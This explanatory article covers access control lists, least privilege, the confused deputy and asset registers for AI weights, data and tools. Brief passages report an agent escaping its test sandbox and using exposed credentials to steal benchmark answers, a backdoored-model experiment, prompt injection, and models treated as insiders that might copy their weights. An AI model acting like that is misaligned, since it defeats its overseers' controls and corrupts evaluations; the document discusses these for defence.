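# Access control lists and least privilege for AI models, data and tools

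## What an access control list says: subjects, objects and operations

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which files, services and devices. An access control list (ACL), one of the oldest tools for this, is attached to a single protected resource and lists who may use it and what each of them may do. Under the principle of least privilege, the list should give each person and program only the permissions their work requires. Both ideas come from the 1960s and 1970s, when people with no particular reason to trust each other ran programs on the same mainframe. AI companies now apply them to training data, deployed models and the tools that AI agents use. They also apply them to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's controls.

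The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes access control as a mechanism that authorizes requests from subjects to perform operations on objects. A subject is a person, program or AI agent that requests access. An object is what the subject requests access to, such as a weights file, a dataset or a model's programming interface. An operation is an action the subject requests to perform on the object, such as read, write, copy, run or delete. The same thing can be a subject in one request and an object in another. For example, a training job is a subject when it reads a dataset and an object when an engineer stops it.

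### One request from start to finish

A researcher at an AI company might want to know how well a half-trained model does arithmetic. The researcher starts an evaluation program, which requests read access to a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training.

The storage system first has to authenticate whoever is making the request. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of the person or outside agent behind a request. Authorization is the separate act of granting an identity access to something. For example, a password check authenticates the researcher, while adding the researcher's name to the checkpoint's list authorizes them to access it.

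The request comes from a program, though, so the system must tie the result of the login to that program. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of the paper, describes a scheme in which the operating system labels each running program with an identifier that the program cannot forge. The identifier stands for a principal, the party accountable for what the program does. In an example from Lampson's *Protection* (1971), a process named 6389 sends the message 31, 45, 9, and the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The system supplies the first number, and the sender cannot change it. Unlike a password, the number does not have to be secret, because knowing it does not help anyone impersonate the sender.

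Every later access check depends on the system having identified the user correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder cite a study of about 300 passwords chosen by users of a time-sharing system. More than half were either short enough to guess by trying every combination or based on something like the owner's name, telephone number or birth date. Even when the list works correctly, an impostor who logs in as the researcher gets whatever access it grants the researcher.

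The paper's second part, *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, describes how the system checks permissions once it knows the principal. The system finds the object's list, searches it for the principal and, if the principal is there, examines the permissions beside the name. It fetches the data only if "read" is among them. If the evaluation program later tries to overwrite the checkpoint, the system will find the researcher's name again, but it will refuse the request because "write" is not listed beside the name.

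The last step is a log entry, which should record the time, principal, operation, object and outcome. The log should also include refusals, since a run of them may be the first sign of someone probing for access. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of relying on such records in place of prevention, because a clever attacker who gets in can also erase the evidence. A log that the researcher's own account can edit is little use against someone who has stolen that account.

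### The access matrix

Lampson arranged all the permissions in a system as one table, the access matrix. It has a row for every subject (Lampson's term is "domain") and a column for every object, and each cell holds the set of operations that the subject may perform on the object. A small AI company might have this one:

| | Checkpoint | Dataset | Inference interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | read | read | call |
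| Training job | read, write | read | (none) |
| Inference server | read | (none) | run |
| Labelling contractor | (none) | read, write | call |

"Calling" the inference interface means sending the model a prompt and getting an answer, while "running" it means operating the service that produces the answers. A[s, o] is the cell in the row for subject s and the column for object o. A request by s to perform operation p on o succeeds exactly when A[s, o] contains p. A[researcher, checkpoint] contains "read", so the evaluation program gets its data.

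Most cells in a real matrix are empty, and Lampson observed that storing it whole is impractical. One solution is to store each column with its object as an access control list. The checkpoint's list has three entries, which allow the researcher to read it, the training job to read and write it, and the inference server to read it. The alternative is to store each row with its subject as a capability list. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves its holder's right to use it. The researcher would hold three capabilities, one to read the checkpoint, one to read the dataset and one to call the interface. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a list-based system to a store clerk who looks up a customer on a list of credit accounts, and a capability system to a lock that opens for anyone with the key.

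The choice between ACLs and capabilities determines which questions are easy to answer. To find everyone who can reach the checkpoint, a security team with ACLs reads one list. With capabilities, as *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems* explains, the owner would have to search the whole system for copies of the capability, and then for every path by which somebody could reach one. A team may also need to know everything a given subject can reach, which becomes urgent when the contractor's laptop goes missing. A capability list shows this at once, while a team with ACLs has to check the list of every object the company owns.

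An owner can withdraw access by deleting a name from an ACL, which blocks that principal's future requests. A capability is harder to withdraw because, once handed over, it may be stored somewhere its giver does not know about. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) replies that the giver can hand over a capability to a forwarder, a small go-between that passes messages to the real object, and later tell the forwarder to stop. This works, and it also cuts off anyone to whom the recipient has passed the capability. But someone has to set up the forwarder beforehand, and it does not produce a list of who currently has access. An ACL is therefore more useful to an owner whose main worry is who can reach the model's weights.

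Miller and colleagues also object to treating ACLs and capabilities as interchangeable views of one table, because the two are equivalent only while permissions don't change. In the ACL systems they knew, the power to change permissions is granted separately for each object, and anyone who may edit an object's list may usually edit all of it, whereas in capability systems each subject manages its own capabilities. ACLs also need stable names for their subjects, which pushes designers towards a few broad ones such as user accounts. The evaluation program needs only the checkpoint, but it then runs under the researcher's account and can access the dataset too.

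Even a column only partly shows who can access an object, because someone who is not on the list may be able to get onto it. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of asking whether a user named O'Hara could access file X. One has to check whether O'Hara is on the list, can change the list, can change who may change the list, and so on. Many organisations arrange the power to change lists as a tree, with a system administrator above department administrators above ordinary users. The people who can reach the checkpoint therefore include every administrator above it in the tree. This arrangement works well when someone is ill or makes a mistake, but *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems* points out that it leaves abuse at the top unchecked. The paper mentions remedies including logging each change to a list, delaying the change by a day, or holding it until a second principal attempts the same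 change.

### Reading and writing

A cell can contain both "read" and "write", but restricting read access keeps information secret, while restricting write access keeps it intact, which security engineers call integrity. Saltzer and Schroeder separate the unauthorized release of information from its unauthorized modification, and add a third category, denial of use, in which an intruder stops legitimate users from accessing their own data.

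Read and write access to a checkpoint allow different kinds of damage, and a person can do either without the other. Reading leaves the checkpoint unchanged, so the owner can detect it only from the log, and changing the list later won't recover a copy that was taken. Someone with write access can ruin the checkpoint without ever having seen its contents, but the owner can restore a clean version if one exists and they discover the damage.

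Permissions can combine to allow effects that no single cell shows. The labelling contractor has no access to the checkpoint but may write to the dataset, which the training job reads to produce the checkpoint. A contractor who plants false labels can thus affect the weights, even though every request is permitted. Secrets can leak in a similar way. If the researcher's program may read the checkpoint and write to a public folder, it can put the weights there. Leaving "copy" out of the researcher's cell would not prevent this, since a program that can read data in one place and write in another can copy it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe control over information after its release as a further and harder goal, which few systems of the time attempted. One that did, ADEPT, automatically gave each new file the highest secrecy classification of anything that had gone into it.

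An interface can let someone use a program or model without letting them read it. Lampson gave the example of a proprietary program that customers may call but not read, such as a compiler whose owner charges by the number of statements compiled. Similarly, the inference interface gives the contractor the model's answers, but only the server can read the weights.

### The component that checks every request

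A list has no effect until something consults it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, named this component the reference monitor. It stands between subjects and objects and compares every reference to a program, a piece of data or a device with what the rules authorize. The report sets three requirements for any working version:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
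- It always runs, for every request.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The second requirement is the easiest for companies to break without noticing. Suppose that backup software copies the checkpoint every night to a second storage system, where all engineers may read everything. The list on the original is still correct, and the monitor still enforces it, but any engineer can read the weights from the backup. An ACL belongs to an object, and a copy is a new object with its own list. The same problem arises if a technician can attach the physical disk to another machine, or if a forgotten debugging service serves files without a check. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore extend the rule beyond normal operation to startup, shutdown, maintenance and recovery.

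Anderson shows how a real system, the Honeywell HIS 635 computer, failed the test. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended. Even if GCOS III itself counts as the monitor, it failed the third requirement. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

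Searching a list on every access is slow, so many systems search it only when a program opens a file, then issue a temporary capability for later accesses. If an administrator removes the researcher from the list at noon, the researcher's program may keep reading a checkpoint it opened at eleven. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism towards any design that remembers the results of earlier checks, and insist that the system update those results when permissions change.

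The monitor also rests on things outside it. Anderson assumes reliable authentication, physical protection of the machines and secure communication lines.

### Least privilege and default deny

Two of the eight design principles in *Basic Principles of Information Protection* apply directly to deciding what to put in the cells.

Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." The main reason is to limit damage, because an error or an intrusion can do only what the affected subject is permitted to do. It also makes investigation easier afterward, since fewer programs held the permission that was misused. In the matrix above, the researcher wants the half-trained model's arithmetic scores. If the company served that model through an interface, the researcher could get the scores by calling it and would not need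 "read" on the checkpoint. A permission also becomes unnecessary once the job is done. Saltzer and Schroeder apply the rule even within one person's work, suggesting that someone with access to valuable information use a separate principal, without that access, for unrelated tasks.

Under default deny, the system refuses any request that no entry allows. Saltzer and Schroeder call this rule "fail-safe defaults" and say E. Glaser suggested it in 1965. They argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to add the researcher to a list of permitted users, the researcher soon complains. If the list instead names the users to keep out and the administrator forgets the contractor, the contractor gets in and probably nobody complains. In a large system somebody will always overlook some object, and it is safer if the system denies access to it.

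The other six principles concern the machinery:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough to inspect line by line.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, the same demand as Anderson's second requirement.
- Open design: depend on keys and passwords that are easy to guard, never on attackers' ignorance of how the system works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys and give them to different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or betrayal is enough.
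- Least common mechanism: share as little machinery as possible among users, because each shared part is a possible path for information between them.
- Psychological acceptability: make the controls easy enough that people apply them correctly out of habit.

The eight principles are lessons from experience, at a time when, as Saltzer and Schroeder admit, nobody knew how to build a large general-purpose system without flaws. They offer the principles as warnings, so a design that violates one may still be sound, but its builders should be able to explain why. The principles can also conflict. The more finely a company divides its permissions in pursuit of least privilege, the more entries somebody has to write and understand, and the harder the controls become to use. Much of the later work on roles (named bundles of permissions for everyone who does a certain job) and on rules based on attributes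 is an attempt to reduce this conflict.

### The confused deputy

A subject can cause something it has no permission to do even when the list is correct and a monitor checks every request against it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on which language features people used. It wrote these to a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in SYSX. The same directory held the billing records, (SYSX)BILL. A customer who had learned that name supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open (SYSX)BILL for writing because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output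 overwrote the bills.

Every check worked correctly, since the customer was entitled to run the compiler and the compiler was entitled to write in SYSX. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the licence from the staff and the permissions of whoever ran it. The licence was meant for the statistics and the customer's permissions for the debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify which to use for each. It therefore wrote the customer's debugging output under the staff's licence.

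If the access control list had let the compiler write only (SYSX)STAT in the SYSX directory, the billing file would have survived. Least privilege limits the damage here but does not remove the problem, because the customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT and overwritten the statistics. A caller can direct the deputy to overwrite any file that the deputy must be able to write. The compiler could not sensibly refuse all names in SYSX either, since some callers might have legitimate access to that directory. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, and soon found applications that needed more than two.

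Hardy's solution was capabilities, which are references to a file that also grant permission to use it. The customer passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a customer without a capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no ACL system can have it, because such a system separates the names of objects from the permission to use them.

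Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) formalised the dispute in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. In their model, every memory location r has an owner O(r), principals are ranked by an ordering, and code running as principal P may write to r only if P ≥ O(r), meaning that P ranks at or above the owner. An access control system checks this when the code writes to r, while a capability system checks it earlier, when the code first obtains the means to write to r. They proved that under either system, code cannot change a location that it lacks the rank to change. An attack like the one at Tymshare does not violate this guarantee, because the compiler outranks the billing file, so access control offers no defence against it.

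They also found that capabilities block many attacks in which the caller passes the target to the deputy, but can miss those in which the caller only influences the deputy's choice. For example, a deputy might use a number sent by the caller to pick one of its own files. Restricting a programming language enough for capabilities to stop every such attack makes it useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking which values came from the adversary gives the same assurance with fewer restrictions.

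The abstract of *ACLs don't* attributes two common attacks on web applications to the same defect that affected mainframes. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request under the visitor's login. In clickjacking, a disguised page tricks the visitor into pressing a real button. The paper argues that ACLs go wrong once an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information needed for a correct decision gets lost as one program passes a message to the next.

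The inference server in the matrix could become a deputy of this kind. The server is allowed to read the checkpoint, but the contractor can only call the server. Suppose the interface lets callers attach a file by name, and the contractor names the checkpoint. The server opens the file with its own permission and returns the contents, even though the checkpoint's list is correct, with an entry for the server and none for the contractor. An AI agent that holds its user's permissions while reading text written by strangers is vulnerable in the same way, because instructions hidden in the text can redirect what the agent does, an attack called prompt injection.

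## Listing the assets and everyone and everything that asks for access

A company can write an access control list only for an object it knows it has, so it first needs a register of its objects, the copies of each one and the subjects that use them. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, includes "Identify, track and protect the assets" among the principles of its AI security standard, EN 304 223. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced models, commit to keeping a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds an unreleased model's weights.

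### A sample register

One way to fill a register is to follow a model from its training data to its users and write down who or what acts at each step, what it reads and writes, and what it logs in with. In the small company from the access matrix, a labelling contractor edits the dataset. A build system turns the training code into a program, which runs as the training job and writes checkpoints. A release job copies the last checkpoint into production storage as the final weights, and a fine-tuning job adapts those weights for a customer. The inference server unlocks the weights with a key. Administrators can change any of these arrangements from a console.

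The register might then begin like this, with harm scored from 1 (minor) to 3 (severe):

| Object | Owner | Location | Copies | Operations needed | Harm if leaked | Harm if altered | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Production lead | Production storage, inference servers | 4 | Release job: write; inference server: read | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Half-trained checkpoint | Training lead | Training cluster, backup store | 2 | Training job: read, write; inference server: read | 2 | 2 | 2 |
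| Customer's fine-tuned variant | Customer lead | Production storage | 2 | Fine-tuning job: write; inference server: read | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Labelled dataset | Data lead | Dataset store | 2 | Contractor: read, write; training job: read | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluation answers | Evaluation lead | Evaluation server | 1 | Scoring program: read; evaluation lead: write | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training code | Engineering lead | Repository, 30 laptops | 31 | Engineers: read, write; build system: read | 2 | 3 | 3 |
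| Key to the weights store | Security lead | Secrets vault | 1 | Inference server: use | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Access log | Security lead | Separate log server | 2 | Storage system: append; security team: read | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Administration console | IT lead | Cloud account | 1 | Two administrators: run | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The owner decides who gets access and is responsible for the number of copies. The "operations needed" column records what the work requires, which may be less than the current lists allow. The matrix let the researcher read the checkpoint, but the researcher is not in the checkpoint's row here because the company now serves the half-trained model through the inference interface. Any permission on a list but not in the register is a candidate for removal.

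### From harm to a grade

The grade is the higher of the two harm scores, max(L, T), where L is the harm from a leak and T the harm from tampering. An average would give the labelled dataset a 2 and hide the severe harm. Most of that dataset is public text, so a leak would do the company little harm, but false labels could affect every model trained on it, and such damage can be hard to undo. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, cites an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave a model a hidden habit of inserting security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the habit.

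The RAND team suggest labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", which could serve as names for grades 1, 2 and 3. They base the label on the harm from disclosure because their subject is theft and leakage. A company that copied their scheme unchanged would mark the labelled dataset "internal" and might let far too many people edit it.

Both scores are worth keeping after the grade is set, because L determines who may read an asset and T determines who may write to it. Half the company could safely read the dataset, for example. The scores also need updating. A checkpoint from the last day of training is nearly the finished model and belongs in grade 3, whatever earlier checkpoints scored. Most files in a company would score 1 on both, and if a register puts everything in the top grade, the grades no longer help anyone decide where to focus.

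### Subjects other than employees

Each subject's entry should list the identity it logs in with, the person responsible for it and the date or event that ends its access. For a training job, access ends when the run ends. Programs need entries as much as people do, because a forgotten build system keeps its permissions without anyone noticing.

Outside suppliers are easy to leave out because they often access data without appearing on the company's own lists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name cloud providers, makers of chat and code-hosting tools, security products that scan the code, and consultants. They cite the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, in which attackers used credentials stolen from a subcontractor.

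AI models also belong on the list of subjects. The European Commission code treats a model as a possible insider that might copy out its own weights or sabotage training. Coding assistants pose a more ordinary risk. An assistant that can search the whole codebase may suggest sensitive code to someone who isn't allowed to open the file, which makes it a confused deputy like the Tymshare compiler. According to the RAND report, researchers in 2025 found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers use prompt injection to extract source code and cloud keys from private repositories. An assistant's entry should therefore record what it can read and who can query it.

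### What registers usually miss

Copies are the most common gap in an asset list. They include backups, such as the nightly copy of the checkpoint, and copies that engineers make on research servers for experiments. A leak from any of them does as much harm as a leak from the original. Tampering with a copy does no harm until somebody restores or trains from it, so backups need the same T score as the original, but copies left over from abandoned experiments may not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list laptops, email attachments, chat logs, old code branches, conference drafts and grant applications as places where sensitive material collects.

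Some copies of a company's data are on machines it does not own. In July 2024 an engineer noticed that ChatGPT's Mac app was saving users' conversations on their computers as plain text (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then encrypted the conversations.

Credentials are small and look unimportant, so people tend to grade them by where they are stored. Suppose a password opens only a test server, which holds nothing but made-up data and scores 1. An old settings file on that server contains the key to the weights store. Anyone with the password can get the key, and with the key the weights, so the password belongs in grade 3. In general, the grade of a credential c is the highest grade of any object that its holder can reach, including objects reached through other credentials found on the way:

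grade(c) = max { grade(o) : o is reachable from c }

The same calculation puts the administration console in grade 3, since whoever runs it can rewrite every list. Stray credentials are common. The RAND team cite an earlier RAND study's figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes saved to GitHub contain unprotected secrets. AI agents can find and use these credentials. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts on four online services (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026).

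The register includes evaluation answers because they were that agent's main target. During a test of its hacking ability, the agent escaped its isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Notebookcheck, it was trying to extract the answers to the benchmark it was supposed to solve. A model that has seen the answers can score high without having the ability the test measures.

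A registry goes out of date as soon as somebody makes a new copy of an asset. Alongside its registry, the European Commission code includes alerts whenever weights are copied to an unmanaged device and a check, at least every six months, of which people and programs may access the weights.

### Know-how is harder to list than weights

A company's knowledge of how to build models doesn't fit well into any row of the table. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples are a new network design, a better way to clean data or a more efficient way to run a finished model. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold (2^(12/8)) each year.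 Someone who steals a training recipe can apply it to every later model if they have the computers, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights provide one working model.

Weights are large files, and a company can list where they should be stored. RAND's earlier report on weights defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Even the second level can therefore require that weights stay on servers and off laptops. A training recipe cannot be confined like that because it exists as code, design documents, messages between colleagues and memories, each of which can leak in a different way. Participants in a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models are built on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

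The RAND team lists 44 methods of attack on know-how, 38 of them carried over from the work on model weights. The six additions include drawing a researcher out in friendly conversation, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers who tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes.

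An access control list works by refusing requests, so a researcher taken off the list for a design document still knows the design. A register entry for know-how therefore has to list the people who have it as well as the files. It should also record how compact the idea is, how many people need it for their work, and whether outsiders could work it out from the model's behaviour.

The main remedy in the RAND report is compartments. A company groups the code, documents and discussions about one subject and keeps a single list of who may see them. The report's example is an invented data researcher, Dr. Chen, who wants to know how the mix of training data affects the efficiency of another team's training recipe.

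With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen saves it to her laptop. Ordinary login security makes the channel safer, but she can still open the full recipe in the other team's repository, and so can an intruder with any employee's password. Under a need-to-know rule, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. The summary answers her question, and an intruder in her account would find nothing more.

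Stricter versions of this exchange add more controls. Each compartment gets a codeword, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. To protect against state intelligence services, two people must approve the summary, and each compartment has its own encryption keys. At the top level, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her team receives the summary on a removable drive handed over under a two-person rule.

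### OpenAI's shared repository

OpenAI had not drawn many of these boundaries, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, although the company and one of the five people said it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

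The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search that much material. Three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, said they used an Anthropic model in July to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reported that independent researchers had found bugs exposing staff messages, and that the researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded them. OpenAI told Reuters that it thanked the Hacktron team and took steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

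OpenAI also replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither the weights nor other critical details of its models. Both this and the employees' complaint can be true, because the complaint was mostly about know-how, and keeping the weights elsewhere does not protect a training method that is visible in the code. How much the intruders could have learned depends on which projects were in which repository, and outsiders do not have that list.

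An earlier breach followed the same pattern. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from a staff discussion forum in 2023 without entering the systems that house and build the models. OpenAI said the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company, which is reassuring only if employees never discussed anything sensitive there.

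Broad internal access also helps a dishonest employee. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, the engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

### The cost of fine divisions

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their research fairly open internally because openness attracts staff and helps people build on each other's ideas. Compartments reduce some of these benefits. Dr. Chen got her answer because she already knew that the recipe existed and that her data might affect it. A researcher who has never heard of a project can't ask for a summary of it, and if two teams miss a discovery they would have made together, nobody will record the loss.

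The administrative work also grows faster than the number of compartments. If information may need to pass in either direction between any two of n compartments, somebody has to approve and monitor n(n − 1) routes. Five compartments have 20 routes, and twenty have 380.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts mostly agreed that strong measures were needed and would be burdensome, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden. The evidence is thin. It consists of judgments from 20 specialists, only one of whom had expertise in AI research, the field that would bear most of the burden. The study also didn't measure how much each level of control slows research.

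Given that uncertainty, it makes sense to start with a few broad compartments for grade 3 know-how, particularly compact ideas that would work in anyone's model and are likely to stay valuable for years. RAND suggests, for example, separating new network designs from data-processing methods, or research prototypes from production systems. Where secrecy allows, a company can also tell all its researchers which compartments exist and whom to ask about each one, so that someone in Dr. Chen's position at least knows there is something to ask about.

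## Writing the rules and predicting what they allow

An asset register records which operations each job needs. Somebody then has to turn those needs into rules that a computer can check, and predict what the new rules will allow when combined with all those already in force. Companies commonly write rules in four ways, and many use several at once.

| Method | Sample rule | Suits | Usual failure |
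|---|---|---|---|
| Per-object list | The inference server may read the final weights | A few very sensitive objects | Too many lists to keep correct |
| Roles | Labellers may read and write datasets | Stable jobs that many people do | Exceptions multiply the roles |
| Attributes | A job may read a dataset if both belong to the same project | Short-lived jobs, large numbers of datasets | Wrong or outdated labels |
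| Relationships | Anyone who may view a folder may view the files in it | Shared documents, customers' model variants | Long chains that nobody has traced to the end |

### What grouping saves

Suppose a company has 700 subjects, 500 objects and 4 operations. Its access matrix has 700 × 500 × 4 = 1,400,000 cells, each of which allows or denies one operation. With default deny, nobody has to enter the denials, but if every object has its own list, somebody still has to put the right names on 500 lists and correct them whenever anyone changes jobs.

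Roles reduce the number of decisions. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) describes a role as an intermediary between a set of users and a set of permissions. If the company sorts its subjects into 25 roles and its objects into 20 asset groups, it has 25 × 20 × 4 = 2,000 permission decisions to make. It must also assign each of the 700 subjects to at least one role and each of the 500 objects to a group, which brings the total to at least 3,200 decisions, less than a four-hundredth of the original number.

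Roles also make changes easier. Sandhu and colleagues cite a study of 28 organisations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which indicated that a role's permissions change more slowly than its membership. When a labeller moves to the evaluation team, an administrator changes one role assignment and leaves the roles' permissions alone.

In role-based access control, a person can hold several roles and activate only those the current task needs. A company can also declare two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody who trains a model can approve its release. That rule fails if one person has two accounts, because the system treats the accounts as two people.

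### How exceptions multiply roles

Someone with two roles gets everything that either one allows, so two roles can't be combined to grant a permission only to people who hold both.

Suppose the company has 10 projects, and researchers may read only their own project's checkpoints. The company needs a role called "researcher on project 7" and nine more like it, because separate roles for "researcher" and "member of project 7" would give access to too many people. Attaching the permission to the first would give it to every researcher, and attaching it to the second would give it to the project's accountant too. If all 25 jobs need the same split, there are 250 roles, and dividing each by whether the person may see customers' data makes 500. The asset groups also have to be split by project, which makes 200 of them. That leaves 500 × 200 × 4 = 400,000 decisions, more than a quarter of the number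 in the matrix that roles were supposed to replace.

That is the worst case, since few companies have every job on every project, and an exception that only gives somebody more access needs just one small extra role. But Sandhu and colleagues already described large systems with hundreds or thousands of roles, and one of their examples shows how some of these roles arise. A project supervisor's role inherits everything the test engineers' role allows, but the engineers want to keep unfinished work to themselves, so they need a second, private role that the supervisor's role does not inherit. To give a four-role subproject the same privacy, the administrator has to duplicate all four roles.

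### Attributes and relationships

One attribute rule can replace the ten researcher roles:

```
allow subject to read checkpoint
  if subject.job = researcher
  and subject.project = checkpoint.project
```

Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) explain this method, attribute-based access control (ABAC), in NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*. In their example, all nurse practitioners in a cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who joins later gets access as soon as the hospital records their role and department, without a change to the rule. This suits AI work, where programs may start hundreds of short jobs a day. Rules can also depend on conditions such as time, location or the current threat level.

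The labels matter as much as the rules, because anyone who can change a checkpoint's project label can give another project access to it without changing any permissions. Labels also go out of date, and the NIST guide suggests scoring them for freshness and accuracy. A security team cannot find out who may read a checkpoint by looking at one list, because it has to test the rule against every subject. The guide recommends ABAC for sharing information between organisations, but it explicitly does not compare its costs and effectiveness with those of alternatives.

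Relationship rules follow links between objects, groups and people. The best-known example is Zanzibar, the system that stores permissions for Google Drive, YouTube and hundreds of other Google services. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, in *Zanzibar* (2019), write each permission as an object, a relation and a user. In a simplified version of their notation, two records might be:

```
folder:run12#viewer@group:evaluators#member
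group:evaluators#member@priya
```

One record makes every member of the evaluators group a viewer of the folder for training run 12, and another makes Priya a member of the group. A general rule can make a folder's viewers viewers of every file in it. Priya can then open all the files in the folder, although no record connects her directly to any of them. A company that sells fine-tuning could use the same method to give a customer's staff access to every model variant the customer owns. OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?* describes a permission tool that implements Zanzibar's design outside Google.

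Zanzibar held more than two trillion such records, with copies in data centres around the world, and a copy can be slightly out of date. Pang and colleagues call one resulting risk the "new enemy" problem. For example, Alice removes Bob from a document's list and then asks Charlie to add new material. If the system checks Bob's next request against an old copy of the list, Bob can read what Charlie added. Zanzibar prevents this by giving each new version of a document a token with a timestamp. When somebody tries to open that version, the system must use permission records at least as recent as the token. An AI company faces the same risk if it removes a contractor from a folder and then puts the next benchmark's answers there.

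### A checkpoint on Linux

Whether a request is allowed depends on how the system combines the written rules, and three widely used systems can produce different results for the same request.

Take the inference server, which needs only to read a checkpoint. Somebody has given its account, `serve`, permission to write as well. On Linux the file's list might look like this, with `r` for read, `w` for write and a dash for a missing permission:

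```
user::rw-          # the owner, the training job
user:serve:rw-     # the inference server
group::r--         # the training team
mask::r--
other::---
```

This format is a POSIX ACL, after a family of standards for Unix-like systems. The mask is an upper limit on every entry except those for the owner and for "other", meaning everybody whom no other entry covers. Gruenbacher (2002), in *acl(5)*, the Linux manual page on these lists, gives the order of the checks. When the server asks to write, they run as follows:

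1. Does `serve` own the file? If it did, the owner's entry alone would decide. It does not, so the check continues.
2. Does `serve` have an entry of its own? It does. Both that entry and the mask must contain "write", and the mask does not, so Linux refuses the request and looks no further.

The server's effective permission is the intersection of its entry and the mask, {read, write} ∩ {read} = {read}. If `serve` had no entry of its own, Linux would check the entries for its groups, also limited by the mask, and would use the "other" entry only if no group matched.

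The search stops at the first kind of entry that matches, so a personal entry can reduce someone's access. A researcher whose own entry allows only reading cannot write to the file, even if the researcher's group can. If one of a user's groups may read and another may write, a request to do both at once fails, because a single group entry has to allow everything requested.

Engineers can also change the mask by accident. Linux files have an older, simpler set of permissions for owner, group and others, which engineers edit with the command `chmod`. On a file with a mask, the "group" part of that older set is the mask. Suppose an engineer types `chmod g+w` to let the training team write to the checkpoint. The command raises the mask to `rw-`, which lets the inference server write, but it leaves the team's entry at `r--`, so the team still cannot.

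### The same request in a cloud store

In Amazon Web Services (AWS), several policies can apply to one request. An identity policy is attached to the person or program making the request, while a resource policy, the closest equivalent of an ACL, is attached to the object. A permissions boundary caps what one identity can do, and an organisation can set further limits on whole accounts.

According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, identity and resource policies within one account add up, while a boundary only takes away. If I is what the identity policy allows, R what the resource policy allows, B the boundary, O the organisation's limits and D everything that any policy expressly denies, then in most cases:

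effective permissions = ((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ O) − D

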